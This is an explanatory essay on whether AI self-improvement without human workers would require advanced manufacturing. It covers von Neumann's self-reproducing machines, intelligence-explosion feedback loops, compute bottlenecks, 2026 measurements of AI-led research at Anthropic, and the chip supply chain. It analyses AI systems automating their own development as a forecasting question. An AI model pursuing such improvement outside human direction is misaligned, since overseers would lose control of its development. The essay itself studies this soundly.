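# Does AI-driven improvement without human production require advanced manufacturing?

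## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI systems could make better AI systems, which could then be better at making their own successors. People have debated it since the 1960s, mostly by asking whether software could come up with the next algorithm or chip design without human scientists. But AI systems run on processors in data centres, and people mine the materials, make the processors, build the power stations and replace whatever breaks. The question here is whether AI systems could go on improving without that human production, and whether this would require more advanced manufacturing than today's.

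Removing people from research and removing them from production are separate changes, and either could happen without the other. An AI system that designs its own successor has taken over the research, but if people still make the chips the successor runs on, production still depends on them. A factory could also run without workers while human engineers decide everything it makes. The two changes would probably also happen at different speeds. One reason, according to *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the Oxford research institute Forethought, is that the loop in which robots make more robots has a longer time lag than the loop in which AI makes smarter AI.

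The best-known argument for machine self-improvement covers only design. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good had sketched a similar idea in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), where he imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. Neither argument covers who would build the new machines, or with what.

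### What "require" and "advanced" can mean

A person who calls advanced manufacturing a prerequisite could be making any of three claims:

1. The research claim: without it, AI systems cannot improve unless human researchers take part.
2. The production claim: without it, AI systems cannot produce their own hardware unless human workers take part.
3. The growth claim: without it, production by machines alone may be possible but cannot grow fast.

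Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Software might improve a great deal on chips that people have already made, which would make the research claim false, but the production claim could still be true. The growth claim is separate because a set of machines that copied itself once a century would count as self-producing on any definition but would matter little over the next few decades.

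"Advanced manufacturing" also has several meanings. In the least speculative sense, it means leading-edge chip making, which uses the most advanced process available for producing processors at the time. This already exists, and people work in it. It can also mean ordinary manufacturing with full automation: machine tools, furnaces, assembly lines and trucks, with robots and software doing everything that people now do around them. This requires no new physics or chemistry, but running it without people would be new. The most demanding sense is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed technology in which machines place molecules at chosen positions (K. Eric Drexler's molecular assemblers are the best-known version). These senses can overlap. A robot-run industry that supplied its own computers would have to include chip making, but molecular nanotechnology, if it worked as its proponents hope,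 might make computers in some other way.

The answer therefore depends on which claim is being made and which grade of manufacturing is meant. Someone who says that AI progress needs advanced manufacturing, meaning that large models run on leading-edge chips, does not contradict someone who says that it needs no nanotechnology. The disagreement over the production claim is more interesting. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation about how automation might spread, Davidson and MacAskill forecast a sequence that starts with human labour under AI direction, moves to autonomous replicators and only then reaches atomically precise manufacturing. Nobody has observed the later stages. On that view, nanotechnology affects how fast machine production grows, but machines could do without workers before anyone had it. A critic could reply that ordinary factories will always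 need some people or outside supplies, and that only molecular machines could remove that need. Whether the critic is right depends largely on what counts as removing it.

### Loops, closure and growth

An improvement loop is a process in which AI systems produce better or more AI systems, which then do the same. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) uses a narrower definition, under which a system improves itself recursively only if it gets better at improving itself. Engineering a faster type of memory meets this definition, but buying more of an existing type does not. The paper also separates direct loops, in which the system makes every modification itself, from indirect ones, in which, for example, human scientists take part. The narrower definition suits research. For production, the number of systems matters too, because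 a factory that only copied itself would still add to the hardware on which AI systems can run.

Closure is the share of a production system's needs that it can supply itself. The term is common in the literature on self-replicating machines. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), which covers a factory that a NASA team designed in 1980, applies the term to parts. A factory that cannot make every one of its component parts lacks parts closure and cannot fully replicate itself. The paper groups a system's needs under matter, energy and information. For AI, it seems better to divide these needs into materials, parts, energy, labour and instructions, because labour is the item in dispute. For instance, a factory that human operators control remotely has only partial closure, even if it makes all its own parts.

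A closed system in this sense still takes in ore and sunlight, but it gathers them itself. An imported part is a component that the system cannot make and must receive from outside. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* uses the nickname "vitamin parts" for imports that are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. It cites preliminary studies of space manufacturing which concluded that a system could reach 90 to 96% closure of matter, though those studies looked at specific production tasks and not at replication. It also splits the test for parts into three questions: whether the system can make every kind of part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough.

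According to the NASA team, whether closure can be complete depends on how many new parts the making of each part requires on average. Every machine that engineers add to make a missing part has parts of its own, and some of those will be missing too. The list of missing parts ends only if this average is below one. As a simplified illustration, suppose each part requires *r* new ones. A starting list of *N* parts then grows to *N*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …), which equals *N*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below one. A list of 1,000 parts becomes 2,000 at *r* = 0.5 and 10,000 at *r* = 0.9, so a system can be closable in principle and still be enormous. Existing industry is the best evidence that the list ends somewhere, because the world's stock of machines, with human workers, does reproduce itself. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

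The seed is the first set of machines from which a self-replicating system grows. People have to build the seed, or at least build whatever builds it, so "without human production" can only mean no human production after some date.

The two remaining measures of speed are payback time and doubling time. Suppose a machine costs 100 and yields 50 a year in new machines of the same kind. It produces its own cost in two years, which is its payback time. The doubling time is how long the whole stock of machines takes to double. It can be somewhat shorter than the payback time, because new machines start producing before the old one has produced its own cost. If they start at once, the stock grows at a continuous rate *g* of 50% a year and doubles in ln 2/*g*, or 0.69/0.5, which is about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the stock also wears out each year, *g* falls to 40% and the doubling time rises to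 about 1.7 years. (For a whole economy that reinvests all its output, the von Neumann growth rate is the highest rate that its production methods allow.) *The Industrial Explosion* reports that the world's stock of robots took six years over its latest doubling, but that industry is full of human workers, so the figure doesn't measure how fast robots build robots.

Individual inputs also have payback times. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that a solar-powered factory must first collect the energy needed to make its daughter factory's solar panels, so the doubling time cannot be shorter than the panels' energy payback time. By the arithmetic above, the minimum would be closer to 0.69 of the payback time, but faster robots still could not bring the doubling time below it.

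Imported parts can limit growth more than their share of the cost suggests. Suppose that imported chips account for 5 of the same machine's cost of 100, so closure is 95%. If suppliers can deliver 5,000 worth of chips a year, the stock can grow by at most 1,000 machines a year, however large it is, so its growth becomes linear instead of exponential. We can therefore infer little about the growth claim from a closure figure unless we also know how fast the supply of imported parts can expand.

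### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

All of this assumes that a machine can copy itself, and there are plausible reasons to doubt that. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the other plus the rules for building it, which suggests that each generation must be simpler than the last. And a machine that contained a full description of itself would seem to need a description of that description, and so on without end.

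The mathematician John von Neumann answered these doubts in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which appeared in print in 1966, after his death. The set-up of von Neumann, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, was a large container in which elementary parts of a few kinds float about. His machine has three working units and a stored description:

- a constructor, A, which takes the description of any machine X and builds X out of the floating parts, using up the description as it goes;
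- a copier, B, which duplicates descriptions;
- a controller, C, which switches the other two on and off in the right order;
- the description itself, written φ(X), a chain of parts that works like a punched tape.

C first has B make two copies of φ(X). It then has A build X, which uses up one copy. Finally, it attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair. Now let X be the machine A + B + C. The system (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) then produces another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), so it reproduces itself. The argument is not circular, because A, B and C work for any X and are defined without reference to this special case. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, noticed that with only two copies the parent gives away its last description and cannot repeat the process. With a third copy, both parent and offspring can reproduce again, as a doubling population requires.

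The machine avoids the infinite regress by using one description in two ways, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) call the key to the design in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The constructor, A, interprets the description as instructions, and the copier, B, copies it as uninterpreted data, so the description never has to contain itself. Living cells turned out to have much the same arrangement, with ribosomes as the constructor, DNA polymerase as the copier and DNA as the description, though Freitas and Merkle warn that the match is incomplete.

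Von Neumann also showed that a self-replicating machine can make other things. If any further machine D is added to the description, the system produces D along with each copy of itself. A self-replicating factory with a useful product is therefore logically no harder to achieve than one without. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, reports that von Neumann pursued a universal constructor, which can build anything its parts allow, partly because he wanted machines that could do arbitrary useful work. Freitas and Merkle quote the researcher Barry McMullin, who calls universality "absurdly overkill" for replication alone. A factory that need only make its own contents and a few products therefore doesn't have to be a universal constructor.

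This logic does not require small scale. An earlier version of the model, from 1948, used signal-handling elements, rigid girders, a "muscle" that contracts, and devices for welding and cutting, none of which had a particular size. Von Neumann advised against choosing parts as small as molecules, since one would then get bogged down in the physics of matter. He did think a large number of parts was necessary, because below some threshold a machine can only make things simpler than itself, while above it a machine can make its equal or its superior. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts but admitted that he had no good estimate. The cell shows that millions of parts can work at small scale, but that many parts could also fill an industrial district.

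Von Neumann's result is limited because it assumes a practically unlimited supply of parts. He also set fuel and energy aside for later, and he acknowledged that treating parts as given left out half the problem, perhaps the more important half. *Theoretical Background*, another section of the NASA study, gives an extreme example in which a robot "reproduces" just by inserting a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. The feat is worthless because someone else did nearly all the making. A data centre in which robots slot delivered processors into delivered racks would be close to that case. So a claim that a system replicates itself means little without a list of what the system receives from outside. Von Neumann's 1948 model took as given all four of the kinds of part, out of eight, that handle signals and logic, which is the work chips do in an AI system.

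## AI systems that improve their own software on existing chips

AI systems can get better without new hardware, because much of AI progress comes from software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. People found most of those improvements. If AI systems could find the next ones, the claim that AI-driven improvement requires advanced manufacturing would be false.

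### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, separates three ways in which AI could feed back into its own improvement:

- In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, training data and the techniques that developers apply after training.
- In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories can turn out better chips.
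- In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build and run the chip factories, and also mine the raw materials, so that the number of chips grows.

The essay measures progress in all three by "effective compute", which is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Its estimates, all of them very rough, are:

| Loop | Main time lag | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Room for growth before physical limits |
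|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and produce new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to take over software work first, then chip research, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate their own training data. Chip research is harder to automate because specialists pass on much of their knowledge in person, and because testing new ideas requires physical experiments. Chip production involves the widest range of physical tasks, and robotics has progressed slowly.

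The earlier loops would probably keep running when the later ones started. The essay therefore defines three kinds of intelligence explosion by how many loops progress needs to become fast and keep accelerating. A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop and happens on a fixed stock of chips. An AI-technology explosion also needs the chip technology loop, and a full-stack explosion needs all three. The essay estimates the chance of acceleration at about 50%, 75% and 90% respectively, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and conflict. People could still do all the physical work in a software or AI-technology explosion, but a full-stack explosion requires machines to replace them.

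### When the software loop accelerates

Replacing human researchers with AI would probably speed up progress at first, but progress could slow again as the easier improvements ran out. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's conclusion that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the return to research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, who can then improve the software further. If *r* is exactly one, the extra researchers only offset the increasing difficulty of the research, and efficiency grows at a steady rate. Each doubling arrives sooner than the last if *r* is above one, and later if it is below one.

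Suppose that AI does all the research, that the speed of research is proportional to the number of AI researchers, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

- With *r* = 1.2, keeping up the same pace after a doubling takes 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as many researchers. The company has twice as many, so progress runs 1.12 times as fast. The next doubling takes 10.7 months and the one after that 9.5.
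- With *r* = 0.8, keeping up the same pace takes 2^(1/0.8), or 2.38, times as many researchers. The company still has only twice as many, so the next doubling takes 14.3 months and the one after that 17.

Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would take a little over six years in the first case and almost 25 in the second. A small difference in *r* therefore changes the timeline greatly, and nobody knows *r* that precisely. Forethought cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that range from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI. It also cites Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is adjusted for kinds of software progress other than efficiency. Both cases above fall well within that range.

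The example leaves out duplicated effort. Researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this effect "stepping on toes". It makes both the acceleration and the slowdown milder, but does not change the threshold, because estimates of *r* from past research already include it. The threshold would change if thousands of copies of one AI model duplicated each other's work more than human researchers do.

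The return can also fall over time because AI is better at improving some parts of the software than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI cannot improve hold it back.

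### The compute objection

The calculation so far includes researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of experiments. If AI systems came up with a hundred times as many ideas, most of those ideas might have to wait to be tested.

How serious this is depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above one, plenty of one input can compensate for a shortage of the other. When it is below one, the scarce input sets a limit. A standard formula for research effort *F*, with equal weight on compute *K* and labour *L*, is

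*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When *K* = *L* = 1, *F* = 1. If the number of researchers then increases 100-fold while the chips stay the same, research effort rises about thirtyfold when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, it rises to only 1.98, and no number of researchers could raise it to 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model AI research with a formula of this kind. If σ is above one, a software intelligence explosion requires a return to research above one, as before. If σ is below one, it requires past improvements to make new ones so much easier to find that even a constant staff of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion. They consider that fairly implausible, so in their model the software route depends heavily on σ.

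A high σ is plausible because more researchers, or better ones, can design each experiment more carefully, drop weak ideas before testing them, and test the rest on small models. Sceptics reply that ideas eventually need a test close to the size of the largest models. Better algorithms do not let a company run more of these tests, since they raise the effective size of the experiments and of the largest model in the same proportion. AI systems could ease this limit if they learned to extrapolate from smaller experiments than people can, but that is a further assumption.

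Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite results. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

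The two answers differ because they use different measures of compute. The price of raw computing fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies shifted spending from staff to compute, as one would expect if compute can replace staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to these experiments, as one would expect if researchers cannot do without them. The same spending therefore supports either conclusion, depending on which measure of compute matters for research.

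The data cannot settle this. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, which means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. The version with large experiments seems closer to what the sceptics have in mind, but it is also the version most weakened by the missing data.

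A fixed stock of chips might limit software progress in another way. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic improvements have so far helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until a company has enough compute to exploit it, and progress on fixed chips would stall however good the AI researchers were. However, people may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their supply of compute was growing. If that supply had been fixed, they might have looked for different ones.

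### What the measurements of 2026 found

Until recently there was little data on how much AI research AI systems do. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published figures about itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They include an index that rates research automation from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did not reach AL5 in any of the work measured.

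Anthropic built the index by extracting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouping them under 542 headings, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI did these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. The company acknowledges that using AI to judge AI work is risky and that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The rise since February is so steep that grading errors probably do not explain all of it, but the exact 26% figure is less reliable.

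Even if accurate, the 26% figure would not show how much faster the research goes. If those tasks made up 26% of working time, AI did them instantly and everything else went at its old speed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The speed-up could be larger, because AI at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work. It could also be smaller if people have to check what AI produces, and The Decoder reported that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

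Direct estimates of the speed-up rose during the year. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster but less than twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By late September, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

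METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and had extensive access to Anthropic, followed with an outside estimate in November. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase. This is the best estimate available, but outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

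A doubled pace does not by itself mean the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that would continue even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. Their calculation, published in September, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for model capability. They take *r* to be about one and find that each doubling of software efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to the score. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

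The observed gain was smaller. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had raised their productivity about fourfold by 2026, which works out to 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from a staff survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but might become so in the near future. METR's later finding makes the second half of that conclusion more plausible, though it does not show what would happen if compute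 stopped growing.

### Open research questions

Part of the reason AI had not taken over research completely may be that it was much better at engineering than at choosing what to investigate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference but not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

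The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human researchers, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

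Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the submissions. Companies have also released stronger models since. A larger uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is how much progress at leading AI companies depends on open questions. Much of it may come from raising a score on a known measure, and agents already beat human experts at some tasks of that kind. There is also some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64% of comparisons of research decisions in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

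### People would still make the chips

All of this happened while the supply of chips was growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, so the companies gained AI researchers and the chips for their experiments at the same time. Holding the chips fixed and seeing whether progress continues would settle the compute objection, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

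If the objection is correct, improving software would soon require more chips. Companies could pay for them with the revenue from better AI, and people would manufacture them. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario of this kind, in which a software intelligence explosion slows after about a thousandfold gain in effective compute. Further progress then depends on how fast factories can deliver more and better chips.

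If the objection is wrong, AI systems could take over all of the research and keep improving for a long time on existing hardware. They could do this without molecular nanotechnology or robot factories, while people still made every chip and built every power plant. This case fits the definition of recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which is an AI system that can design and develop its own successor autonomously, "given enough compute". People would have to keep supplying that compute, because data centres need constant electricity and their chips eventually fail.

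## The supply chain for advanced chips

Leading-edge chip making is the only one of the possible meanings of "advanced manufacturing" that AI already depends on, so it provides the strongest case that some advanced manufacturing is a prerequisite today. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips but do not make them. Most of them hire the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to do so. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in October 2026 that almost every AI company works with TSMC, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). TSMC buys its machines and materials from thousands of other companies, a few of which have no substitute.

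### From silicon to patterned wafers

Chip production starts with very pure silicon, which wafer makers melt, pull into a single crystal and saw into thin discs called wafers. The largest wafer makers are the Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and SUMCO. A chip factory, or fab, then builds the chips on each wafer layer by layer. For each layer, machines deposit a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, project a pattern onto the resist, bake and develop it, and etch away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. They may also bombard the wafer with ions to change its electrical properties before stripping off the remaining resist. The whole process involves hundreds of steps and can take up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* in the 2025 annual report of ASML, a Dutch equipment maker.

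In modern fabs, overhead rails carry wafers between machines in sealed boxes and software runs most of the steps, so people rarely touch the wafers. They install and repair the machines, work out why chips are failing, and bring new processes into production.

Fabs also need a constant supply of chemicals, some of which come from very few places. An analyst in Manufacturing Dive (2026) reports that one Israeli company controls nearly 40% of the world's supply of bromine, which fabs use in etching, and provides 97% of South Korea's bromine imports. A machine economy that made its own chips would have to extract and purify such materials as well as run the fabs.

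### Lithography

Lithography is the step that prints the pattern, and it determines how small the features of a chip can be. The smallest feature a machine can print is roughly

CD = *k*₁ × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how much of that light the optics gather, and *k*₁ depends on the rest of the process. With *k*₁ at 0.3, an older machine that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres and has an aperture of 1.35 can print features of about 43 nanometres in one exposure. A machine that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light of 13.5 nanometres and has an aperture of 0.33 gets down to about 12. Fabs can print finer patterns with DUV by exposing a layer several times, but this takes more masks, more steps and more time. The names of processes, such as "2-nanometre", no longer correspond to the size of any feature.

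ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML says about 80% of what goes into its machines comes from its 5,100 outside suppliers. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is its only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can build. ASML warns investors that it would effectively be out of business if Zeiss stopped production for long.

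The engineers are also hard to replace. ASML reports that people with the necessary expertise are scarce, that it usually cannot find them in other industries, and that new employees take longer to train as the machines become more complex. Its support engineers help keep the machines running around the clock at customers' fabs.

Some of this expertise may not be written down. ASML still supports the PAS 5500, a machine it introduced in the early 1990s, and nearly all of those it sold are still running. To keep them running until at least 2035, the company has had to recover lost documentation, reverse-engineer parts and make up for the knowledge it loses as experienced engineers retire. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine needs a complete description of itself. ASML has had trouble keeping such a description of a machine from the 1990s, so an AI system would probably have to rediscover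 much by experiment before it could build an EUV machine without people.

Lithography equipment lasts a long time, which would help a machine economy. About 95% of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. If an automated industry could maintain its machines, most new ones would add to capacity instead of replacing old ones.

### Memory and packaging

An AI processor needs fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply this as high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Memory makers also need EUV machines, so they compete with TSMC for ASML's limited output. Memory companies accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expected its memory-related sales to rise by about 75% over the year.

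Packaging then joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the chips sit side by side on a base that carries the wiring between them. According to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, TSMC mass-produces packages with five times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that demand for CoWoS remained strong in October.

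Packaging should be easier to expand than EUV lithography because the patterns are much coarser. ASML shipped its first machine for advanced packaging in 2025. The machine uses light of 365 nanometres, the longest wavelength in ASML's range. ASML claims it is up to four times as productive as existing equipment.

### How long new plants take

TSMC is expanding faster than ever. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan. The company used to have four or five fab buildings under construction at a time, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026.

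Its projects give some idea of how long a leading-edge plant takes:

- TSMC announced its second fab in Arizona in December 2022. By October 2026 it had finished the building and was installing equipment, and it expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. That is more than four and a half years from announcement to production.
- In October 2026 it announced an additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. That would be between 15 and 20 months after the announcement, though work on the site may have started earlier.

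The difference suggests that experience matters a great deal. In Tainan, TSMC is expanding a site where it already makes such chips and has builders and suppliers nearby, while in Arizona it had to establish much of that from scratch. A robot industry that had already built several fabs might come closer to the Tainan schedule, but its first fab could take much longer.

After a chip plant is built, it still needs time to reach volume production. Elon Musk is developing a plant called Terafab with Tesla and SpaceX. The plan is to make a test chip in May or June 2027 and start volume production in the second half of 2028, though Observer reports that Musk admitted considerable uncertainty about these dates. TSMC plans a similar gap for its next process, A14, with trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Engineers spend much of this time finding out why chips fail and adjusting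 the process until enough of them work.

Even TSMC's expansion may not be enough. Wei said in October that the shortage was still large and that he could not tell whether it would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their orders. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that AI company leaders consistently named AI chip manufacturing capacity as the main limit on how fast they could add computing power. These companies have plenty of money, so the problem is mostly how quickly the supply chain can produce chips.

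### Where AI speeds up production

AI helps most with steps that consist largely of calculation, such as chip design. In 2021 Google researchers published a machine-learning method that arranges the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, and Google has used it for its own AI chips. Other researchers dispute whether it does better than good conventional software, and layout is only one part of chip design. Still, design is the part of the supply chain most like the software work that AI already does well.

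Preparing the patterns is also mostly calculation. Light spreads and distorts as it passes through the machine, so engineers have to alter the pattern on the mask to get the intended print. They work out the changes by simulating the optics and chemistry. ASML increasingly uses machine learning to make these simulations faster and more accurate.

Inside the fab, software analyses measurements of the wafers and automatically corrects the lithography machine's settings for each exposure. People could not make these corrections fast enough. Better inspection also helps chipmakers learn from mistakes sooner. ASML's newest electron-beam inspection machine can reveal faults up to a month and a half earlier than electrical tests at the end of production. Speakers at a 2026 lithography conference described AI-powered process control as increasingly central to chip production, according to *AI Is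 Both the Problem and the Solution Driving Semiconductor Manufacturing Forward* (2026), a press release about the event. Many of the speakers sell or buy such systems, so this is weak evidence of how much time AI saves.

These improvements can get more working chips out of an existing fab. They help much less with building fabs and lithography machines, where people still pour concrete, assemble optics, connect pipes and test equipment. ASML has invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral, partly to use AI in its own research and operations, but it warns investors that AI may not improve its technology. Its latest generation of EUV machines, which has a larger aperture, took almost ten years to develop. AI might have shortened the design work considerably, but people would still have had to build prototypes and find their faults.

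Production time also limits how much a faster design process can help. If a wafer takes several months to get through the fab, engineers can test only a few successive versions of a chip each year, however quickly AI can propose the next one. They can try several designs in parallel, and simulation can replace some of the tests, but probably not all of them.

### Would chips limit an automated economy?

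Forecasters disagree about how much chip supply would limit the growth of a fully automated economy. Robots and AI systems need processors, so doubling the number of both every year would require roughly doubling the supply of processors each year, unless each robot or system came to need less computing. Sceptics doubt that leading-edge chip production could grow that fast with current technology.

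Recent growth gives them some support. ASML expects its EUV revenue to rise by more than 45% in 2026, though some of the increase may come from higher prices. At 45% a year, revenue would double in about 1.9 years. ASML still expects demand for its lithography machines to exceed what it can make in both 2027 and 2028, even though it plans to increase output substantially.

Capacity grows faster than the number of machines, however, because the machines also improve. ASML's current standard EUV model processes 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor. TSMC expects its annual capacity for 2-nanometre chips to more than double in 2027, but that process is new and growing from a small base, so the total supply of leading-edge chips will grow more slowly.

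The optimists reply that chips are only a small share of the capital an automated economy would need, so it could afford to spend far more on them than today's economy does. They argue that it could also make up for long construction times by starting more fabs at once. If capacity doubles every year and a fab takes *T* years to build, the capacity under construction at any moment must be 2^*T* − 1 times the capacity already running. This ratio is one for a one-year build, three for a two-year build and seven for a three-year build.

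That is affordable if fabs are a small part of the economy, but the supply of equipment may still be a limit. Each of those fabs would need lithography machines, and each machine would need optics. If Zeiss could not expand fast enough, more spending on fabs would produce buildings without the machines to make chips. Calculations based on national statistics can easily miss a bottleneck like this because the statistics combine lithography machines with other equipment.

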